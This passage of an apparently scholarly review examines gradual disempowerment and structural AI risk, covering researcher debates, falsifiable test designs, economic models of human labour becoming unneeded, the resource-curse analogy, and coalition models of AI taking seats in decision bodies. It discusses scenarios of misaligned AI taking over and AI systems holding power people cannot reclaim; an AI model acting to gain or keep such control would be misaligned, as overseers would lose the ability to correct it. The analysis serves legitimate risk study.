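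If gradual disempowerment is as slow as Davidson expects, it should also produce evidence as it happens. Industries and governments will automate at different speeds, and researchers could compare them. Researchers would need to choose what to measure before the changes happened, because it would be hard to find out afterward how often officials had overruled an AI's advice.

Rudolf Laine, who wrote about the intelligence curse with Luke Drago, argued in reply to Greenblatt that people should not work only on the most clearly defined dangers. He distinguished between blocking a specific route to catastrophe, which he called the more obvious kind of work, and maintaining the conditions that have made societies work, such as powerful people prospering when ordinary people did. He thought people had been right to resist communism in the 1950s, before they agreed that market economies would raise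 living standards more. The example shows that people sometimes have to act without proof, but it does not help a funder choose among unproven projects.

### Skills, careers and comparative advantage

The DeepMind researchers also set structural risks aside because they are much harder for an AI developer to address. Most would require new norms or institutions, which a company cannot create by changing how it trains a model. Individual alignment researchers can find these risks harder to work on too. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to study gradual disempowerment may benefit from a background in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science, in addition to machine learning. Someone who has spent five years learning to train and test models would lose much of the benefit of that experience by moving to political science.

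Some structural work does need technical skills. ACS's bargaining experiments took a lot of engineering, and Greenblatt's favourite remedy would too. He would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that these firms could compete to offer the AI most loyal to its user. Alignment research can also help governments directly. The DeepMind researchers point out that if developers can train a model to meet almost any target, regulators can set standards that are hard to define precisely, such as treating users fairly.

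Researchers disagree about whether strategy-stealing would work for people who own little, how strongly competition would push leaders to give up control, and how soon misaligned AI could take over. These are questions of fact, so better evidence could change their minds. Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be a loss at all, which is a question of value. He compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them.

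Which problem someone should work on also depends on their comparative advantage. An engineer who agrees with Kulveit about everything may still do more good in alignment, and a political scientist who thinks misalignment is more dangerous may still contribute more by studying how governments treat citizens they no longer need. Most alignment researchers' decision not to switch is therefore weak evidence of how serious structural risk is. It could be a sensible division of labour, but only if enough people with other skills work on structural risk.

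## Stating the risk so that it can be tested

Apart from the question of priority, critics say that the argument is too vague to assess, that nothing could refute it, and that it gives a new name to risks people already study. Supporters could answer much of this criticism by stating the risk as claims that evidence could contradict.

### Vague terms

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023), David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. He argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He thought the word "accident" excused developers who ignored an obvious danger, because it suggested that nobody could have foreseen the harm. To him, "misuse" suggested a supervillain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

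Many of the replies were about the word "accident". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said engineers use it for exactly the kind of obvious danger that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody was at fault.

Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, asked what would be left of the dispute if everyone replaced "accident" with "an outcome that the people who switched on the AI did not want". Krueger replied that this still assumes a single program for someone to switch on. Byrnes gave an example that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse", in which two countries at war each tell their AI to win, both systems obey, and everyone dies in the crossfire. The two agreed that accident and misuse were a poor way to divide the risks. But Byrnes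 worried mainly about power-seeking AI, which its designers clearly would not have intended, and he treated cases where intentions are unclear as marginal. Better definitions would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which dangers are likely.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* has a co-author who came to see the category as needless abstraction. Their more specific complaint was that if a risk counts as structural when incentives "mostly" cause it, "mostly" needs a definition, and nobody has given one. This is a good reason to stop sorting risks into categories, but it doesn't undermine a claim about one incentive and one outcome. An investigator can ask whether competition led Uber to switch off an emergency brake without deciding what kind of risk the crash was.

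The central term in gradual disempowerment is vaguer, because supporters of the idea rarely say how much control people have now. One commenter pointed out that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy already cannot reliably make a company switch off a data centre. Another replied that a large enough majority could get a law passed. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore disagree about whether disempowerment has begun, if one measures control by what a majority can do and the other by what a supermajority can do.

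*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows what a precise definition looks like, for one person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = value the person could attain alone − expected value of what they attain with the adviser

Both values are measured by the goals the person had at the start. Someone who often follows good advice can score zero or less, so taking advice does not by itself count as disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, likewise separates deference from disempowerment, according to whether the deference distorts someone's beliefs, values or actions.

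Because the definition fixes the person's goals at the start, it leaves out advice that changes what the person wants, which is the kind of change Kulveit and colleagues fear in culture. It is also hard to apply to a whole society, because there is no version of that society without AI to compare it with. Kulveit and colleagues admit that for many of the systems they want to measure, researchers lack any outside reference point.

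### What would count against it

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables and offering no theory that data could refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the argument, since critics say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. A commenter objected that evidence doesn't have to be empirical, which is fair, because a valid argument from well-supported premises is a reason to believe its conclusion. But premises such as "firms that keep close human oversight lose ground" are empirical, so someone still has to check them.

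They were writing about a different kind of catastrophe, but a slow process is more open to the charge. A factory closure fits the story of gradual disempowerment, and so does an economic boom, because people could grow richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may be unable to recognise the harms in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for armed forces, where officers might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

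The charge is partly correct, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. A society that has not recovered after 50 years might recover in the 51st. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends testing intermediate steps, such as how often people detect a specified danger in time to respond, and how often their response works. Each test needs a stated setting, observation period and criterion for success.

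Most of the seven steps set out at the start of this report can be tested in this way:

| Step | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 3. AI replaces people in almost all roles | Jobs that AI can do cheaply keep their share of total wages for years |
| 4. Competition makes delegation hard to refuse | Firms that keep people in charge hold their market share |
| 5. Institutions that stop needing people neglect them | Heavily automated governments follow public opinion as closely as before |
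| 6. Losses in one area spread to others | Workers who lose income win stronger legal protection |
| 7. The loss becomes irreversible | Institutions that automated their decisions hand them back to people |

One such result would not refute the whole argument, but several should lower confidence in it. Economic growth is not in the table because both supporters and critics expect it.

Researchers can also make a claim unfalsifiable by choosing the wrong measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, of major corporate decisions, and of the creation of popular content. These figures measure how much people have delegated to AI. If a researcher uses them to measure lost influence, step 5 becomes true by definition, because more delegation would always count as less influence. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how well democratic mechanisms affect outcomes. That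 measure could hold steady while AI use rose, so it could prove them wrong.

### What is left after misalignment and power grabs

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson called gradual disempowerment a useful lens on misalignment and concentrated power, but doubted that it was an important risk in its own right. He knew of no scenario that disempowers everyone, including the elite, does not depend on misalignment, and is about as plausible as an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup. One of the 2025 paper's coauthors objected to the plausibility requirement, arguing that a risk can be worth studying without being as likely as the worst ones, and Davidson agreed to qualify his wording.

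Misalignment accounts for less of the problem than it first seems to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on it, and the coauthor who answered Davidson described an intermediate case. Suppose developers know how to build aligned systems, but competition keeps firms from using them because they perform worse than carelessly built ones. Misalignment then causes the harm, but competition explains why it persists, and a better alignment technique would help only if it reduced performance so little that firms would adopt it.

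Davidson conceded that power could become concentrated in a new way, through markets and culture and without a plot, even if the outcome is familiar. Laws and audits that catch plotters would do little to prevent that.

Structural AI risk is harder to separate from ordinary political economy, because companies already break laws and wealth already buys influence without AI. Some supporters regard AI as continuing a long trend, while others think that everything changes once people's work is no longer needed. Only the second view makes a prediction that the study of wealth and lobbying does not. It predicts that institutions will neglect people more as they need them less, even where wealth has become no more concentrated. If researchers looked for that additional effect and did not find it, the charge that structural AI risk is a redundant idea would largely be right.

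### Conflict, mobilisation and reinterpretation

One supporter argued that formal power can quietly lose its substance, citing Britain's tax office, which still collects revenue in the king's name though the king has little say in how the government spends it. A critic replied that the monarchy did not lose its power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne.

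Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection systematically. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examined the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and concluded that they contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely. They leave out the balancing kind, in which a loss provokes a reaction that limits it. He names several sources of such reactions:

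- **Reinterpretation.** People respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank, and a widespread belief that AI causes lay-offs can change politics even if the lay-offs have other causes.
- **Mobilisation.** English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers did so in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.
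- **Divergence between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so a single worldwide slide is unlikely.
- **Reactance.** People who feel that something is restricting their freedom often try to win it back, though others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them.

Jedlička thinks these reactions could come before the technology does. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

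The charge that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict is somewhat overstated. They consider balancing feedback but expect it to fail. They argue that a government with automated surveillance and autonomous forces could predict and stop a revolt, and they doubt that the state could safely restrain the economy. But they do not explain why people would wait to resist until the police were automated, and the outcome could depend on whether resistance or automation comes first.

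Jedlička's history doesn't settle this either. He notes that the machine-breakers' effects were often short-lived, so they are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He also concedes that some paths still end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

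His critique leaves steps 2, 3 and 5 of the argument largely intact. Institutions may still treat people well partly because they need them, AI may still replace much human work, and a government that no longer needs its citizens may still neglect them. The critique weakens step 4, because organised workers can make delegation costly, and step 6, because a loss in the economy can produce a gain in politics. It also makes a worldwide, permanent loss less likely than the original paper implied.

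Jedlička's alternative is also hard to test. A social singularity could halt AI, fail to halt it, strengthen governments or overthrow them, and he says its timing is hard to predict. A theory that allows so many outcomes is harder to refute than the one he criticises. He acknowledges that researchers still need to work out when each mechanism becomes decisive. Divergence between countries is the most useful part of his theory for this, because it gives researchers cases to compare.

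### Five things a testable claim must name

1. **The institution.** "Society" is too broad. A ministry, a court system or the banks of one country will do.
2. **The measure of human influence.** It must be able to stay level while AI use rises.
3. **The cause.** The claim should say what changes, and how to tell its effect from that of other changes at the same time.
4. **The size and date.** Without a size, any small decline counts as a success. Without a date, a supporter can always answer "not yet".
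5. **The refuting result.** The researcher should write this down before collecting the data, along with any result that would leave the claim untested.

Jedlička's point about reactions complicates testing, because a warning can make people act and so prevent what it predicted. Researchers should therefore also record the main countermeasures they expect. Otherwise, a successful warning will look the same as a false theory.

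### An example: labour taxes and responsive government

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments will listen less to citizens as taxes on human work make up a smaller share of government revenue. They give no figures, so every number in the test below is invented for illustration, except those from a published American study.

The institutions are the national governments of 20 democracies. The measure of influence, R, compares what happens to popular and unpopular proposals:

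R = share of popular proposals that become policy − share of unpopular proposals that become policy

If governments adopt 45% of the changes that most people want and 15% of those that most people oppose, R is 30 percentage points. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) did related work on 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, so the data are obtainable. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites, the citizens generally lost. R can therefore be high merely because rich and ordinary people want the same thing. A stricter version would count only proposals on which they disagree.

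The cause is a fall in the share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages. That share can also fall because a government cuts payroll taxes or the population ages. Researchers could partly separate the effect of automation from these other causes by using each country's mix of jobs before 2026 to predict how much automation would reduce the share.

The claim could then be that, in democracies where automation cuts the labour-tax share by at least 10 percentage points between 2026 and 2032, R will fall by at least 10 points between the decades 2017–2026 and 2032–2041, relative to democracies where the share holds steady.

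A rough calculation shows whether anyone could test this. The data divide into eight groups: popular and unpopular proposals, in both decades, in both sets of countries. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (2.8 ÷ 0.10)² × 1.525 ≈ 1,200 proposals

The 2.8 is the standard multiplier for that chance and that level. The 1.525 is the sum, over the eight groups, of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of proposals adopted. The total is about 9,600 proposals, or 24 per country per year. That is a minimum, because decisions made by the same government tend to be correlated and 20 countries is a small sample. If the expected fall in R were only 5 points, the test would need about 38,000 proposals, so a small effect may be impractical to detect.

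The claim would be refuted if R held steady, or fell by clearly less than 10 points, where labour taxes shrank. It would also be refuted if R fell just as much where they did not shrink, or if R started falling before labour taxes did, since something else would then have caused the fall. If R fell only where wealth had also become more concentrated, the claim would add nothing to ordinary political economy. If hardly any country lost 10 points of its labour-tax share by 2032, the claim would remain untested, and supporters could not treat the lack of a refutation as evidence for it.

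If labour taxes shrank but citizens instead protested and governments stayed responsive, the claim as written would be false, probably because of Jedlička's balancing feedback. A supporter who expects responsiveness to decline only where people do not mobilise should say so beforehand and choose a measure of mobilisation, such as working days lost to strikes.

Supporters could also reply that a government which still gets 40% of its revenue from wages depends on workers almost as much as one that gets 50%, and that neglect begins only when the share nears zero. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such tipping points among their open questions. The reply is reasonable if supporters name the level in advance. But nobody could test the claim until a government had nearly stopped needing its citizens' work, and by the supporters' own account, citizens would then have little power to act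 on the answer.

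## Economic models of human irrelevance

The argument that institutions will neglect people they no longer need assumes that the economy will stop needing human work. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has worked out what that would require.

### When computers can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI developers learn how to do every economically valuable kind of work with computers, including physical work through robots, and that computing power (compute) keeps growing without limit.

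He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, because as the economy grows, either the amount of this work must grow too or its price will rise without limit. His examples include food and energy production, decision-making, defense and policing. People value supplementary work, such as hospitality, literature and the work of judges, but the amount of it can stay fixed without holding back growth.

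Restrepo concludes that computers will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one such job while growing compute expanded everything else, that job would hold back the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable. People may still do some bottleneck work alongside computers, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

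An invented example shows what happens to wages. An island has 100 workers who do office work and repairs. Copying a year of one person's work takes 10 units of compute, whichever job it is, and each unit of compute adds $5,000 to the island's output:

output = $5,000 × (units of compute + 10 × 100)

No employer will pay a worker more than $50,000, because 10 units of compute do the same work for that price. The wage doesn't fall below $50,000 either, because each worker frees 10 units of compute to produce $50,000 of something else. If compute grows from 1,000 units to 999,000, output grows from $10 million to $5 billion while the wage stays at $50,000, so the labour share falls from 50% to 0.1%.

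Restrepo argues that workers in this economy would be poor only by comparison. As a group, they would earn at least as much as before, because they could otherwise withdraw to a zone without AI and produce as they do today. This argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because people in the zone would have to compete with AI-run firms for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. But people who own no land would not receive the rents. Anton Korinek, by contrast, expects wages to shrink as machines that can do any job accumulate (*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, 2024).

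Restrepo's result describes a limit that, by his own figures, is some way off. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If compute doubled every year, it would take about 16 to 23 years to catch up. This is only a rough guide, because the date would come sooner if software could do a job with much less computation than a brain uses.

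The path there also matters. If compute is scarce, firms automate each job only when it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a job can disappear as soon as someone finds a way to automate it. Workers whose skills remain scarce would earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement but a widening "AI employment gap" for young workers, which had reached 19%. These findings are compatible with the early stages of either path.

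### One job that only people can do

Now suppose that computers on the island can do office work but never repairs, and that islanders always spend 80% of their income on office work and 20% on repairs. Nothing else changes.

| Units of compute | Output if computers can do repairs | Wage | Labour share | Output if only people can do repairs | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10m | $50,000 | 50% | $10m | $50,000 | 50% |
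| 9,000 | $50m | $50,000 | 10% | $48m | $96,000 | 20% |
| 99,000 | $500m | $50,000 | 1% | $326m | $651,000 | 20% |
| 999,000 | $5bn | $50,000 | 0.1% | $2.1bn | $4.1m | 20% |

At 1,000 units the results are the same, because people can cover all the repairs and still do some office work. As compute grows, everyone moves into repairs, and their pay rises with the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) contains a general proof: under this spending rule, one essential physical task that machines can never do keeps the labour share above zero for good. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with physical skills that people find easy.)

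The constant 20% depends on the spending rule. If islanders had to spend a growing fraction of their income on repairs as repairers became scarcer, the labour share would rise towards 100%. If they readily switched from repairs to other goods, wages would still rise but the labour share would fall towards zero.

The example matters for human influence because it shows how much a strike would reduce output. At 999,000 units, a strike by half the workers would cut output by 0.05% if computers can do repairs and by 13% if only people can. In the second case, a strike by all the workers would stop the economy. Restrepo ends with the same point, writing that "In the AGI world, we would not be missed," whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

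The island with human repairers is also less than half as rich by the last row. A country could create human-only work by law, for example by requiring judges or police officers to be human, but this would reduce its output and might leave it behind a rival without such a law.

Restrepo's assumptions rule out such a job, and he defends this with the example of a therapist. He argues that an AI might lack the human touch but, with enough compute, could make up for it by always being available, never tiring and knowing the patient perfectly. This is a claim about what patients would choose, and he offers no evidence for it.

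In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation is faster than the growth an economy could sustain on capital alone, wages stop growing and the labour share falls to zero. If it is slower, new capital keeps making the remaining human work more valuable, so wages keep growing even if individual jobs are eventually automated. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, cite this model as evidence that wages plummet by default, but it gives that result only when automation is fast enough, and economists can measure how fast it is.

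### Taxes and the bargain between rulers and citizens

A labour share of income near zero does not by itself take away anyone's vote, so the political half of the argument depends on showing why rulers who don't need workers would stop sharing power with them.

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains by building schools and running fair courts, and citizens with their own earnings can more easily make demands.

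Suppose a government takes 30% of wages. If a year of schooling costs it $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $60,000, the government gets $18,000 back in tax. If AI can do most of the jobs that schooling leads to, so that the year adds only $20,000 to earnings, the government gets back $6,000 and loses $4,000. It may still pay for schools because voters want them, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

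On the island where computers can do everything, a 30% tax on wages raises $1.5 million however much compute there is. But at 999,000 units of compute, a 1% tax on the income from compute would raise $50 million, enough to pay every worker $500,000 a year. Whether the government would pay it out depends on who controls the government. If the islanders received the money but had no say in the decision, that would be an example of relative disempowerment.

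*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), by Korinek and Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia, describes two stages of this tax problem. While AI is replacing workers, governments could rely mainly on taxing consumption. Later, if autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources, human consumption becomes too small a base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, because a heavy tax now leaves less to tax later. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that taxes on labour income "simply cannot function" in Restrepo's long run. A wage tax would still raise as much as it does today, but it could not pay for a state that grew with the economy.

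Taxing AI would also make a government depend less on its people for revenue, a change Drago and Laine suggest watching for. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when more countries' revenues look like those of these two.

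The measure is flawed because the source of a government's revenue cannot fully explain how it governs. By Drago and Laine's own figures, the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil, yet the two countries are governed very differently.

Rulers also have a reason to keep people content when they need them as soldiers. Drago and Laine borrow an example from Morgan MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth then spread more widely. If autonomous weapons replaced mass armies, rulers could lose this reason to keep people content, even in countries that still taxed wages.

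### Larger organisations run by fewer people

Roger Myerson, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, reached a similar worry through a different argument. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which divided workers into "networkers", who could work from home over the internet, and "caretakers", who had to work in person.

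Networkers, the people who work in the networks that run large organisations, receive text, data and images, apply their experience, and send out more of the same. Computers can learn to do this from enough examples, so Myerson thinks AI could in principle replace people in any job they can do remotely. Earlier, as motors replaced muscles, electric communication made human brains more useful, and a growing share of people became networkers in the twentieth century. Myerson suggests that this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread.

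AI could reverse the trend by making administration cheap. Companies and government departments could grow while fewer people directed them, and many of the rest would go back to looking after local matters. People might also invest less in their own education if employers paid less for human intelligence, so Myerson proposes taxing AI to subsidise schooling.

Myerson's argument needs much weaker assumptions than Restrepo's. The labour share could stay well above zero, and human repairers could prosper, while a few people decided what the large organisations did. A study that tracked only wages would miss this loss of influence.

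The repairers might still have the power to strike, which Myerson does not weigh against the loss of middle-class jobs. They would have to organise to use it, and many caretakers work alone or in small groups. Whether scarce physical work leads to political influence therefore depends on unions and professional bodies as much as on technology.

Myerson's remedy is to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. In earlier work on federalism, he argued that responsible local government helps democracy by giving new leaders a chance to prove themselves to voters before they compete for national office. Local politics would also be a natural way for caretakers to have a say, since their work ties them to a place.

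A related paper in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce casts some doubt on this. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig examine Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets outperform central planners because useful knowledge is scattered among local people, such as shopkeepers who know their customers. If AI can extract that knowledge and process it centrally, planners could outperform markets for the first time. Much of local people's bargaining power would then shift to whoever controlled the AI systems.

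### How much oil states can show

Drago and Laine's main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments. Political scientists disagree about whether this tendency exists.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can tax less and hand out more, so citizens demand less say in government. They can also spend more on security forces. And oil wealth does not move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to produce demands for democracy. This last reason closely resembles Myerson's point about the middle class.

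Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In many of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy. Menaldo later argued that causation may run the other way, because weak states that cannot collect ordinary taxes turn to oil.

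Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the two sides were looking at different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and took the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to change at that point, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil hindered democracy afterwards.

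Haber and Menaldo's method is the right one for judging AI, since the question is what happens within a country as its revenue changes. But the reply suggests that the harm depends on the money reaching the government directly. A tax on AI profits, the obvious way to protect people's income, would create the same kind of revenue and so could cause the same harm. How governments pass the money on therefore matters. Restrepo mentions two options, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource whose returns belong to everyone. Norway's oil fund, worth more than $1.7 trillion, or $300,000 per person, shows that a state can hold such wealth for its citizens. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden's caution that Norway already had democracy, an honest bureaucracy and an active press before it found oil.

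Norway may not be unique. In a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are both autocracies, and each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, explain the difference by the threat of revolt, which pushes some rulers to build welfare states. Omani children became healthier although Omanis did not gain the power to replace their ruler, so people's welfare can improve without their influence increasing.

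Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect rulers with advanced AI to be able to stop a revolt. They argue that AI could be worse than oil in other ways too, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers. Oil may be worse in one respect, since oil states sell mostly to foreigners, whereas many AI companies depend on customers at home, at least until firms trade mainly with each other.

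Given this dispute, Drago and Laine's argument remains plausible for autocracies, where outside money probably helps rulers stay in power, but there is little support for the claim that the same money would undo an established democracy.

### The economists' research agenda

Economists have begun to organise research on these questions. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set out nine "Grand Challenges". They define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total-factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical average. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, published a version of the paper in 2026.

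The three also ran a conference at Stanford in September 2025, where they asked participants to assume such AI already existed and work out the consequences. Restrepo's paper came from that conference, so it was not meant to show that his assumptions will hold. In July 2026 the three and the economist Tom Cunningham organised a call for urgent preparation, which sixteen Nobel laureates supported (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

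Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, lists the agenda's main questions. The table sorts some of them by whether an answer would show how much people can change what institutions do.

| Challenge | Questions that bear on human influence | Questions only about income, output or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | What will the main bottlenecks be? | How can economists detect an AI-driven growth explosion early? |
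| Innovation | None | Where will AI automate discovery, and how much faster will innovation be? |
| Income distribution | None | Will AI displace most workers, and who will receive the gains? |
| Decision-making and power | Will one AI system dominate, or many? Will AI spread expertise more widely? | Will large retailers gain an advantage over small shops? |
| Geoeconomics | How will AI change the balance of power between states? | Can governments regulate AI with military uses without slowing growth? |
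| Information | Will AI-made content overwhelm what people produce? | How can markets reward useful information? |
| Safety and alignment | What incentives would make developers serve society's wider goals? | How do the costs of safety compare with its benefits? |
| Meaning and well-being | Should work keep its present importance in society? | What gives people fulfilment in a world without work? |
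| Transition | How can societies prepare for crises such as mass unemployment or conflict? | How can governments reduce the cost of adjusting? |

The growth question is in the middle column because of the island's repairers. Economists normally study bottlenecks for their effect on output, but if the remaining bottleneck is human work, workers keep the power to withhold it. With little extra effort, researchers could study both output and this power by examining who does the scarce work and whether those workers can act together.

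The agenda's questions about power, as Wladawsky-Berger lists them, are mostly about markets. In an earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) asked more directly how AI might shift political power and what it would mean for authoritarian regimes and democratic government. They also warned that a highly centralised system could make better economic decisions while eroding individual liberty.

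Questions about income are easier to fund as well as to measure, since Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund mostly supports work of that kind. Korinek and Restrepo both have ties to Anthropic, and Restrepo disclosed that he joined its Economic Advisory Council in May 2025. These ties are no reason to doubt Restrepo's mathematics, which anyone can check. A political economist without such ties could add more by studying what governments do with revenue that does not depend on their citizens' work. That researcher could start with Andersen and Ross's finding about the 1970s, because nationalisation changed where the money went but not how much citizens worked.

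## Mathematical models of delegating decisions to AI

Growth models can show when an economy stops needing human work, but people could lose their say in decisions while they still have jobs. Several researchers have therefore modelled the delegation of decisions to AI. Some study who can settle a decision once AI takes part in it, while others study why people would hand decisions over or whether AI systems would keep serving people who had done so. These models mostly work out the consequences of their assumptions, so their usefulness depends on how well those assumptions can be checked.

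### Who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, measure human influence by which groups can settle a decision. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if it could no longer settle the decision after losing any one member.

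Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. A five-seat committee that decides by majority shows how these measures behave. Any three members can settle a vote, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time:

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
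|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The size of a minimal coalition stays at three, so the change shows only in who the members are. The first AI member removes the most all-human coalitions, six of the ten. With two AI members, the three remaining people can win a vote without AI support only if they all agree. With three AI members, people cannot win a vote without AI support, and the AI members can outvote them.

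The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance, military operations and critical infrastructure. Such a minimum could mean that every deciding group must include a person, which gives people a veto, or that people must be able to decide without AI, which gives them the power to act. On a five-member committee that decides by simple majority, both versions allow up to two AI members. If decisions need four votes, people keep their veto with up to three AI members but lose the power to act once there are two. If removing a member also takes four votes, people could not remove those AI systems without AI support.

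Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people lose influence:

- **Human disenfranchisement** means that fewer people take part. If the committee shrinks from five people to one, that person decides everything.
- **AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own, as in the table.
- **AI agenda control** means that an AI system shapes which options people get to consider. Suppose it picks three candidates for a job out of 40 applicants, and five people then vote. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, but none of them can appoint the other 37.

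Counting coalitions in the final vote would miss agenda control. To capture it, a researcher would have to model the choice of shortlist as a separate decision in which the AI system alone is decisive.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee with one remaining member has reached this state, but a five-person committee that requires unanimity has too, because only all five together can decide anything. The number of coalitions is therefore a poor warning sign unless researchers also record who belongs to them.

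In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave an end state that AI systems control: the AI systems would have to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons are plausible, but they do not follow from counting coalitions. If a human parliament appoints the committee, it can quickly replace all five AI members. If the committee appoints its own successors, three AI members may be enough to make the change permanent. To judge whether a loss of control is reversible, a researcher must look at who can change the rules as well as who makes the decisions.

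The model's most important assumption is that a human vote represents human influence. An official who approves whatever the AI recommends still counts as a person, and an AI member that votes exactly as citizens instruct counts as AI. Researchers can easily count seats and votes in a court or a central bank. Most decisions in a ministry involve no vote, so they would first have to work out whose agreement is really needed.

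### Agency audits

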